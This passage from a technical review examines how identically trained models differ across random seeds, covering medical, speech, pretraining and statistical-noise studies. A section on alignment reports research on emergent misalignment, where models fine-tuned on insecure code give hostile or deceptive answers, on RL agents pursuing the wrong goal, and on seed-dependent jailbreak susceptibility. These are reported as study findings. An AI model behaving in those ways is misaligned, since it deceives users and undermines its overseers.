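The kidney models predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records. Those records contain physiological information, such as blood test results, and also signs of the hospital's routine, such as the hour at which staff order the tests. A model that relies on the routine may fail where the routine is different, so the researchers altered the timing and selection of laboratory tests in the records and measured the effect. They also tried removing the timestamp from the model's inputs.

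On the altered records, the spread across the 15 models grew from about 1.2 to 1.7 points, a modest increase for so few models. The models also used three different types of recurrent cell, the component that carries information from one time step to the next, so the random seed is not the only possible explanation for their differences. The experiment suggests that the ordinary test does not determine which signals a model uses, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments with pixelated images or swapped sentences.

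The genetic experiment used linear models rather than neural networks. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so within one population several of them carry almost the same information. D'Amour and colleagues identified 129 clusters of such variants and built 1,000 predictors. For each predictor, they drew one variant at random from each cluster and fitted a linear model to data from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database.

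Like x1 and x2 in the two-feature example, two variants in a cluster are interchangeable only as long as they occur together. They occur together less reliably in people of different ancestry, so the choice between them matters there. The researchers ranked the predictors by accuracy in the British group and again by accuracy among non-British participants. The correlation between the rankings was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A developer who chose the best predictor for the British group would therefore do little better in the other group than one who chose at random.

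The method explains part of this low correlation. The protocol compares models whose ordinary scores are nearly equal, and much of the small difference between those scores is likely to be noise, which cannot predict anything. The correlation would probably be stronger across a wider mix of good and bad predictors, but that is little help to a developer who has already discarded the bad ones and has to choose among the rest.

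### How well the spread measures the problem

Changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set. The models share their data, architecture and settings, and in several of these experiments most of their starting weights. Ordinary training also favours some solutions over others, as it did with the four-tile images. D'Amour and colleagues therefore regard the variation they found as a lower bound on how much acceptable models can differ. The genetic experiment is less limited in this way because it sampled directly from a set of interchangeable solutions instead of relying on an optimiser to find one.

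The lower bound applies to the real differences between models, which a measured standard deviation can still overstate. Small test sets add chance variation, as they may have done for the skin images. The effect can be large even in an ordinary test. For the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but estimates only 0.21 points for the distribution the test set was drawn from.

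These two errors do not cancel out, because they have different sources. A larger stress test reduces the chance variation in the scores but does not reveal models that the seeds missed. More training runs produce more of the possible models, but if the test is small, each model's score is still noisy.

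## Retraining experiments on large pretrained models and agents

The models in those experiments were small by current standards. Developers now usually adapt a much larger pretrained model to their task. Doing so might reduce underspecification, since more data rule out more wrong solutions and all the adapted copies start from the same weights. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that larger models vary less on ordinary tests, but their behaviour outside those tests can still depend on the seed.

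### Adapting a large speech model

In the speech-recognition experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, training runs that started from the same weights still produced models that behaved differently. The researchers adapted Granite-Speech-2B, which combines an audio encoder, a language model of about two billion parameters, and a projector that compresses the encoder's output and passes it to the language model. They left the encoder and the language model's original weights unchanged and trained only the projector and a small set of added weights, about 53 million parameters in all. The trained weights also started from identical values in every run, so the seed could change only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network dropout switched off.

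The training data were 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Across the six seeds, the word error rate, roughly the share of words a model gets wrong, varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A developer who picked the model with the best LibriSpeech score would have picked the worst one for Common Voice. This reversal may be a coincidence, because the LibriSpeech scores were too close for their order to mean much.

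Common Voice is also harder, and error rates tend to vary more when they are higher. Even as a share of the average error rate, though, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 1.1 percent on the easy LibriSpeech recordings to 4.7 percent on the harder LibriSpeech recordings and 18.6 percent on Common Voice, so difficulty explains some of the increase but probably not most of it. The small size of a test set does not explain the increase. When the researchers enlarged a set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread across seeds barely changed.

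The seed also affected who received good transcriptions. On Fair-Speech, a dataset with demographic labels, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, spanned 4.68 points across the six seeds. This range was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error from a single run. To compare the seed's effect with that of a design choice, Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the projector compresses the audio. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85 percent of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8 percent. For gender and age, however, compression accounted for about 90 percent.

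A replication with an eight-billion-parameter model used only three seeds and gave a span of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs usually span a narrower range than six. If the results follow a bell curve, the 8.57-point span across six runs would shrink to about 5.7 across three. The larger model's 2.66 is below that, so it may be more stable, but three runs are too few to be sure.

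More data helped in some cases. The seed had a larger effect than compression on 23 of 30 measures of the gaps between groups with 460 hours of recordings, but on only 6 with 960 hours, which included less clean recordings. These comparisons do not show how much the 8.57-point span would shrink. Quantity alone probably does not explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the spread across seeds by 37 percent, and training for three passes over the data instead of one also increased it. The greater variety of the data may have helped, but an attempt to separate variety from quantity was inconclusive.

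### Repeating the pretraining

All the speech models of a given size started from the same pretrained model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the pretraining 278 times, which was feasible because their models were tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The training text described relations between 5,175 cities, each identified only by a code. For example, one statement gives the distance between cities 6400 and 8995 as 728. The text never gave the cities' coordinates, so a model had to infer their locations from the relations.

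Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to find the angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In every training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from the two groups, so a model needed a single map that covered both.

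The 278 models had pretraining losses (average prediction errors) within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 scored no better than models that had never seen a statement connecting the two groups. Yet most had learned the task for cities in the same group, with a median accuracy of 0.89. Choosing models by loss would hardly have helped, since the 10 percent of models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best, about as many as a random choice would.

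To rule out the remaining differences in loss as the cause, Yang and Park fine-tuned saved versions of 266 models from when each first reached the same loss. The results still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They had a correlation of 0.84 with the results from the final versions, so most of the ranking was already in place when the models reached that loss.

The pretraining seed affected accuracy far more than the fine-tuning seed. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 90 percent of the variance in accuracy. They had chosen those seven to include very good and very bad models, which inflates the figure, but it was still 74 percent for 43 models chosen at random. They also took ten runs and paired the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original result did not predict how well its starting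 weights or data order would do in a new pairing, so a developer could not get another good model simply by reusing the starting weights of a lucky run.

Yang and Park suspected that the cause was the model's internal representation of the cities, and tested this by changing it. Giving a model the true coordinates during training raised accuracy on mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90, while giving it shuffled coordinates made no difference. They also trained two models that generalised poorly to bring their internal activations closer to those of a model that generalised well. After fine-tuning with this objective still applied, the two scored 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead made their predictions more like that model's, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.07.

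Copying the representation transferred the ability while copying the outputs did not, which is strong evidence that the representation is a cause. The representation is only a partial explanation, because the improved models still did worse than the best original ones, and Yang and Park could not identify which of its properties matters. The result also means that testing a pretrained model's outputs may be a poor way to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning.

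They then checked the result on Pythia, a family of small language models trained on ordinary text, using ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes. The models learned facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They were then tested on naming the person's country, which requires combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the models with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 across those with 410 million. Each model had only one fine-tuning run, so some of this spread may come from the fine-tuning. Copying the representation of a strong 160-million-parameter model raised the weakest one's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control that held the model close to its own original representation. Copying worked only in the deep layers. Similar transfers succeeded in the larger models.

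### Whether larger models converge

For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose losses had spiked during training. But the models often gave different answers to individual questions. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four options, where two random guessers would agree a quarter of the time, this corresponds to agreeing about 62 percent of the time. Models this small make many mistakes, so they can disagree often even when their accuracy is similar.

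Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds at each size to examine how the differences develop. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If two models assign probabilities p(s) and q(s) to token s, the difference between them in a given context is

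KL = sum over all s of p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s))

which is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The researchers averaged this over about 4,700 tokens of text and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models are learning | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Stable |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
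| 256 to 2,000 | To use the preceding words | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | To use longer contexts | Falls slowly, faster in larger models |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the models were diverging, so a falling loss does not mean that different runs are approaching the same solution. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they started, while the larger ones became more alike.

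Convergence also depended on the kind of word. Models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, they ended up further apart than before training. An average over ordinary text can hide this divergence because frequent words make up most of the text.

The random seed can also affect whether a small model learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Depending on the seed, some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

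Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, imitated repeated training in a larger model by randomising its final attention layer and output layer, then training it further, 80 times for each data mixture. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 percent of the data, the runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. All the runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format from the same mixture, but its runs split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer questions. A larger model may therefore be consistent on skills that a smaller one learns only sometimes, and still vary on harder ones.

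Larger models' scores on ordinary benchmarks are fairly stable. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with about 10,000 questions, and about 2 points on a test with only 100. On every benchmark, it was smaller than the margin of error from the limited number of questions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found similarly small variation in reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. Stable scores on ordinary benchmarks do not rule out underspecification, and Madaan and colleagues did not test their models under distribution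 shift.

### Agents that follow different cues

Agents are models that choose actions. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely. An agent can remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, which suggested it had learned to seek the goal's colour rather than its shape.

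Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler maze that cut training from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. In each experiment they changed only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. The agents all learned to reach a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, most of the first 100 agents preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. Most agents remained competent in the new mazes.

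The agents probably differ partly because they rely on different colour channels. Computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at either. A green line looks like the goal to an agent that relies on the green channel, but is much harder to recognise for one that relies on red. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line on a plain black background, they split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. Their choices in this test explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel is probably an important cause but not the only one.

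Some behaviours were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested them on eleven pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, ten new runs have about a 2 percent chance of including one. A small retraining experiment can show that behaviour varies, but it will probably miss outcomes this rare.

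The training pipeline affects an agent's behaviour in partly predictable ways. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 different sequences of goals and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced agents after a second stage, and shape usually mattered more than colour. But Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so their results do not show how much an agent's behaviour would change with another seed.

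### Alignment training

Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one seed.

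| Model | Parameters (billions) | Increase in misalignment, first seed | Increase in misalignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

*Statistically significant.

The three mixed results are weaker evidence than they look, because a nonsignificant increase of 0.99 and a significant increase of 2.06 may not differ significantly from each other. Still, two of the mixed results come from models with 70 and 671 billion parameters, so size does not guarantee that repeated fine-tuning runs will lead to the same conclusion.

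Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping before it appeared preserved an average of 93 percent of the task performance. But the last safe point varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

It is less clear that emergent misalignment is underspecification in the strict sense, which requires that a better-behaved model could score equally well. Stopping training early did not reduce task performance in two of the seven cases of misalignment, but it did in the other five. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search across different learning schedules that found no strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If that result holds more widely, some emergent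 misalignment is closer to a structural failure, in which a model can behave better only by scoring worse.

The pretraining run also seems to affect refusals. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and found that the requests a model refused depended more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data. Later training choices can also increase or reduce the variation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that the political views a model expressed varied with the seed, and varied least after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

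Some trained behaviour barely changes between random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned an open model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test, a larger spread than any difference they had found between training recipes. Yet all three reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did, possibly because the training examples demonstrated the language of reasoning directly.

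### Frontier models

Nobody has published a comparable experiment in which a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, was pretrained several times. The main obstacle is cost. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training its suite of models with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and the largest of those models has only 12 billion parameters. Single runs remain normal even in research on much smaller models. *SPICE* (November 2026), a study of pretraining methods, used one seed per configuration so that it could use its compute to tune the settings. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of up to seven billion parameters but repeated only two configurations, both at three billion parameters, using three seeds for each.

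Alignment research has the same limitation. Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) come from a single trained model, because testing one model many times takes much less compute than training another. Many test episodes give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but they don't show how a model from a second training run would behave.

The evidence from models with hundreds of billions of parameters comes from fine-tuning copies of the same pretrained model, usually with two or three seeds. These experiments don't vary the pretraining seed, which was the larger source of variation in Yang and Park's experiments. Extrapolating from small models could overstate or understate the variation in large ones. Larger Pythia models made more similar predictions on ordinary text, but the spread on the two-fact questions was about twice as wide at 410 million parameters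 as at 160 million.

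## Statistical evidence that some of the variation is noise

Retraining experiments can make models look more different than they are, because limited test sets add chance variation to the scores. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan measured how much of the spread between runs comes from this chance variation, using far more runs than any of the experiments above.

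Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test images. The study used four training lengths, from no training to 64 passes over the data, with 60,000 runs of each. After 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Some seeds scored over 95 percent, making about a tenth fewer errors than the average run. The two leading methods on CIFAR-10 have usually been less than a point apart, so a developer might be tempted to keep such a seed.

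Jordan tested whether the highest-scoring seeds had really produced better networks by splitting the test images into two halves and comparing each network's accuracy on them. A better network should do well on both. After 64 passes through the training data, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not even above average on the second. Developers who retrain many times and keep the highest-scoring model therefore gain almost nothing on new images, and that model's score overstates its accuracy. By contrast, networks trained for only four passes that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

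### Independent errors

The fully trained networks made nearly independent errors, so knowing that a run misclassified one image barely helps predict whether it misclassified another. For example, 36.2 percent of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97 percent of runs should get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Only five of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images differed by more than two percentage points from the rate predicted this way.

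A run's score is then like the result of 10,000 coin tosses, each with its own bias. Such tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured standard deviation was 0.149. Jordan's estimator uses the small gap between these figures to calculate the real spread, which is how much accuracy would vary between runs on unlimited images from the same distribution.

Suppose the test has n cases and a share p_i of runs get case i wrong. A single run's error on that case is either 1 or 0, so its variance across runs is v_i = p_i(1 − p_i). The run's test error is the average of its n errors. Its variance across runs, V, therefore has the same two parts as in Zhou and colleagues' analysis of language tests:

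V = (sum of all v_i + sum of the covariances between different cases) / n²

With an unlimited test set, two cases drawn at random would practically never be the same case. The v_i terms would then make no difference, and the variance of the true error rate would equal the average covariance between two different cases. The test set contains n(n − 1) such pairs, counting each order separately, and their average covariance is an unbiased estimate of that quantity. There is no need to calculate every covariance, because the equation above gives their sum as n²V minus the sum of the v_i. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives

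true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × (V − sum of all v_i / n²)

The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce on their own.

A test with two cases is enough to show the calculation. Imagine two pipelines, each with four equally likely outcomes of training.

| | Cases each of the four models gets wrong | V | Noise term | Estimated true variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | none; first; second; both | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
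| Pipeline B | none; none; both; both | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In both pipelines, half of the models get each case wrong, so each v_i is 0.25 and the noise term is (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. Pipeline A's models have test errors of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The variance of these errors is also 0.125, so subtracting the noise term leaves 0, despite the apparently large difference in quality. Pipeline B's test errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.25, so the estimate is 2 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.25. Its models really differ, because a model that gets one case wrong always gets the other wrong too.

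For the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 64 passes, the estimator estimates the true standard deviation at 0.033 points, so about 95 percent of the variance in their test scores was noise. After four passes, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the estimated true one was 0.52, so most of that spread was real.

The estimator needs many runs when the real spread is small. A variance estimated from ten runs has a relative standard error of about 47 percent, so ten runs would have been too few to detect that 5 percent of the variance was real. With 60,000 runs, the relative standard error is about 0.6 percent.

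### How much noise to expect

Jordan also explains why test scores have to vary, using a property that many pipelines roughly have, called class-wise calibration. It means, for example, that if about 35 percent of runs label certain images "cat", about 35 percent of those images really do show cats. For a calibrated pipeline with two classes and little real spread between runs, the standard deviation of the test error is about

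√(e / 2n)

where e is the average error rate. An error rate of 5 percent on 1,000 test cases gives 0.5 points from noise alone. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in the measured spread.

Equally accurate runs can still make different decisions. Under the same calibration assumption, two runs with error rate e disagree on a fraction e of cases, half the 2e maximum from the theory section. When Jordan trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 128 passes, two runs disagreed on about 5 percent of the test images, and a tiny change to a single starting weight caused almost as much disagreement as a new seed.

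The test cases may happen to be easier than average, which raises every run's score. Retraining does not reveal this kind of luck because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, repeating a test on the same questions cannot reveal it. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) finds that averaging over more runs reduces the noise specific to each run but not the noise that all runs share. In the example with 5 percent error and 1,000 cases, the standard error for one run is 0.69 points, and averaging over more runs could not reduce it below about 0.47.

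### Where the differences are real

Unstable training can produce real differences in quality. Jordan also ran the paraphrase experiment with the larger version of BERT, whose test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points across 1,000 runs. The estimated standard deviation from real differences alone was 2.08 points, whereas most of the smaller version's spread was noise. Keeping the best of several runs can therefore produce a better model with the larger version. With the smaller version, the runs in the top 15 percent on validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

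The true spread can also change much more than the measured spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the size of each training step) from its best value on CIFAR-10, the measured standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated true variance became five times as large.

Distribution shift is the most important exception for underspecification. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and applied the estimator to five test sets.

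| Test set | Contents | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary test images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New images collected in the same way | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

The estimator already removes the noise from limited test sets, so that noise does not explain the larger spread on shifted images. With 1,000 runs, the true value for ordinary images could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.05, but this uncertainty hardly affects the contrast with sketches. Among 50 runs, two will typically differ by more than a point in accuracy on sketches. Even that gap is much smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues measured on pixelated images with a different network, so the size of the effect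 depends heavily on the shift.

Accuracy on ordinary images explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy on each of the three shifted sets. As in the genetic experiment, this is partly because the ordinary scores are noisy. Only about 8 percent of their variance reflected real differences between models, so they could have explained at most about 8 percent of the variation on sketches, even if true ordinary accuracy had completely determined accuracy on sketches. Accuracy on ObjectNet was also almost unrelated to accuracy on sketches, although the real spread was large on both. Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were more closely related, probably because both contain many drawings.

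Even without a shift, seeds can make a real difference to measures other than accuracy. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 copies of an image generator and drew ten sets of images from each. They scored the sets with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. The standard deviation was 0.44 between models and 0.14 between sets from the same model. Averaging over ten sets reduces the 0.14 to about 0.04, so nearly all the variation between models came from the models themselves, not from which images were drawn. The standard deviation between models was only about 1.3 percent of the average score, but larger models had a similar relative spread.

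Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied Jordan's comparison of two halves to certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verification program can prove that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, and checked 100 inputs for each network. Among the digit networks, the standard deviation was 0.06 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. Independent results on 100 inputs could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97, so the networks' differences in certified robustness are clearly real.

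On the Mars images, the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31, and Le and Cao conclude that a seed's advantage may not carry over to new inputs. Noise could explain much of this result, because at five of the six sizes of change they tried, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points, close to the most that independent results could produce.

Fine-tuned language models may also differ in real quality. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variance between their Greek-reasoning runs was roughly twice the variance expected from the limited number of questions. Independent errors cannot produce more than that expected variance, so the excess suggests a real difference between the runs. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of variance.

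### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Other research seems to suggest that a model's accuracy on ordinary data is a good guide to its accuracy under distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models that differed in architecture, settings, training time and amount of data as well as seed. It plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100 percent. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Accuracy on ordinary data explained 99.6 percent of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy among 219 models, and 98.4 percent of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years among 162 models. The models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount.

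Miller and colleagues prove that such a line can appear in a simple case, where two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. The accuracies of linear classifiers lie close to a line, and the deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The proof requires that the shift's direction not depend on the classifiers. If someone chooses the direction to harm a particular model, the relationship can fail, much as it did with the random-feature networks in the theory section.

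The line also fails for some natural shifts. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95 percent accurate on the hospitals in the training data had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The variation remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so the seed was not the only cause.

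Checking whether accuracy follows a line normally requires labelled data from the new setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, did it without labels by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, first on ordinary data and then on shifted data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line, so they could use it to predict accuracy under shift, with an average error of at most two points. On Camelyon17, both relationships were weak, and developers can treat a weak agreement trend as a warning not to rely on ordinary accuracy. Agreement can also mislead, because networks that use the same unreliable cue may agree on wrong answers. In experiments with such a cue, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement was higher than accuracy would suggest.

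Models with higher ordinary scores sometimes perform worse under shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) repeatedly retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17, varying the seed and the number of passes over the data. The ten networks had been pretrained with different seeds. For most of them, the retrained versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but the pattern was clearer when they added a penalty that made the models rely on different features. They also found inverse relationships to varying degrees on four of five other datasets.

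The choice of models can determine which pattern a study finds. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the pretraining seeds together, the inverse trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. They interpret a vertical line as underspecification and a falling line as a structural failure.

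The choice of test data also affects whether accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on the original data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks show this rising line because their shifts do not make the harmful cues unreliable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the line can slope downward when a misleading cue is combined with wrong training labels that the model has memorised. The line still rose when training stopped before the model had memorised those labels.

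An overall trend can also hide an opposite trend in much of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on another. The models' accuracy on the hospital systems used for training had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the new one. But an algorithm that searched for cases with the opposite relationship found about 55,000, roughly three quarters of the test set from the new hospital system, on which the correlation was −0.60.

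The researchers measured the negative correlation on models they had not used to search for it, which makes a chance finding less likely. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong showed only a weak positive one, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation. The subsets with a negative correlation ranged from three quarters of the X-rays to about 6 percent of a set of drawings. The search shows that such groups of patients exist, but not that a hospital's patients would ever consist mainly of one such group.

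### The trend and the spread around it

Equally accurate models can show large differences under shift even when ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy under shift across many models. Suppose accuracy under shift has a standard deviation of 15 points across a varied collection of models, and ordinary accuracy explains 99 percent of the variance. The remaining 1 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 × √0.01 = 1.5 points. Two models with identical ordinary accuracy would then typically differ by about two points under shift, even though a plot of the two accuracies would look like a line. Jordan's spread of 0.257 points on sketches would be too small to see in such a plot, since ordinary accuracy could still explain 99.97 percent of the variance.

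The trend comes mainly from differences between weak and strong models. Runs of one pipeline have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the trend predicts nearly the same result for all of them and cannot explain why they differ. It helps a developer choose between architectures with very different scores, provided that it holds for the relevant shift.

The trend predicts only how a typical model with a given score will perform, so someone assessing one frozen model also needs to know the spread around the trend. On Camelyon17, a model that scores 95 percent could perform almost anywhere between chance and excellent at a new hospital. The spread gives a range of plausible results but does not show where the frozen model falls within it. If the assessor can get enough labelled cases from the new hospital, testing the model on them is more informative than the trend or the spread.

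## Disagreement about individual cases in decision systems

Accuracy is an average over many cases, so equally accurate models may make different decisions about the same loan or parole application. Researchers have several ways to measure how common this predictive multiplicity is and how severe it is for each person.

### Measures of conflict

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures for a whole dataset. Both compare a reference model h0, usually the one a developer would deploy, with every other model h in the near-optimal set:

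ambiguity = average over cases of [maximum over h of 1(h(x) ≠ h0(x))]

discrepancy = maximum over h of [average over cases of 1(h(x) ≠ h0(x))]

where 1(...) is 1 if the two models disagree on case x and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result at least one other good model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of results that would change if the developer switched to a single other model.

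Other measures describe one person's case. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define the conflict ratio as the share of models on the losing side of a vote. If n1 of K models answer yes and n0 answer no,

conflict ratio(x) = min(n1, n0) / K

which is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random agree. Cooper and colleagues (2024) introduced it for models trained on different samples of the data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, adapted it to a fixed collection of models, for which it equals

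self-consistency(x) = 1 − n1·n0 / [K(K − 1)/2]

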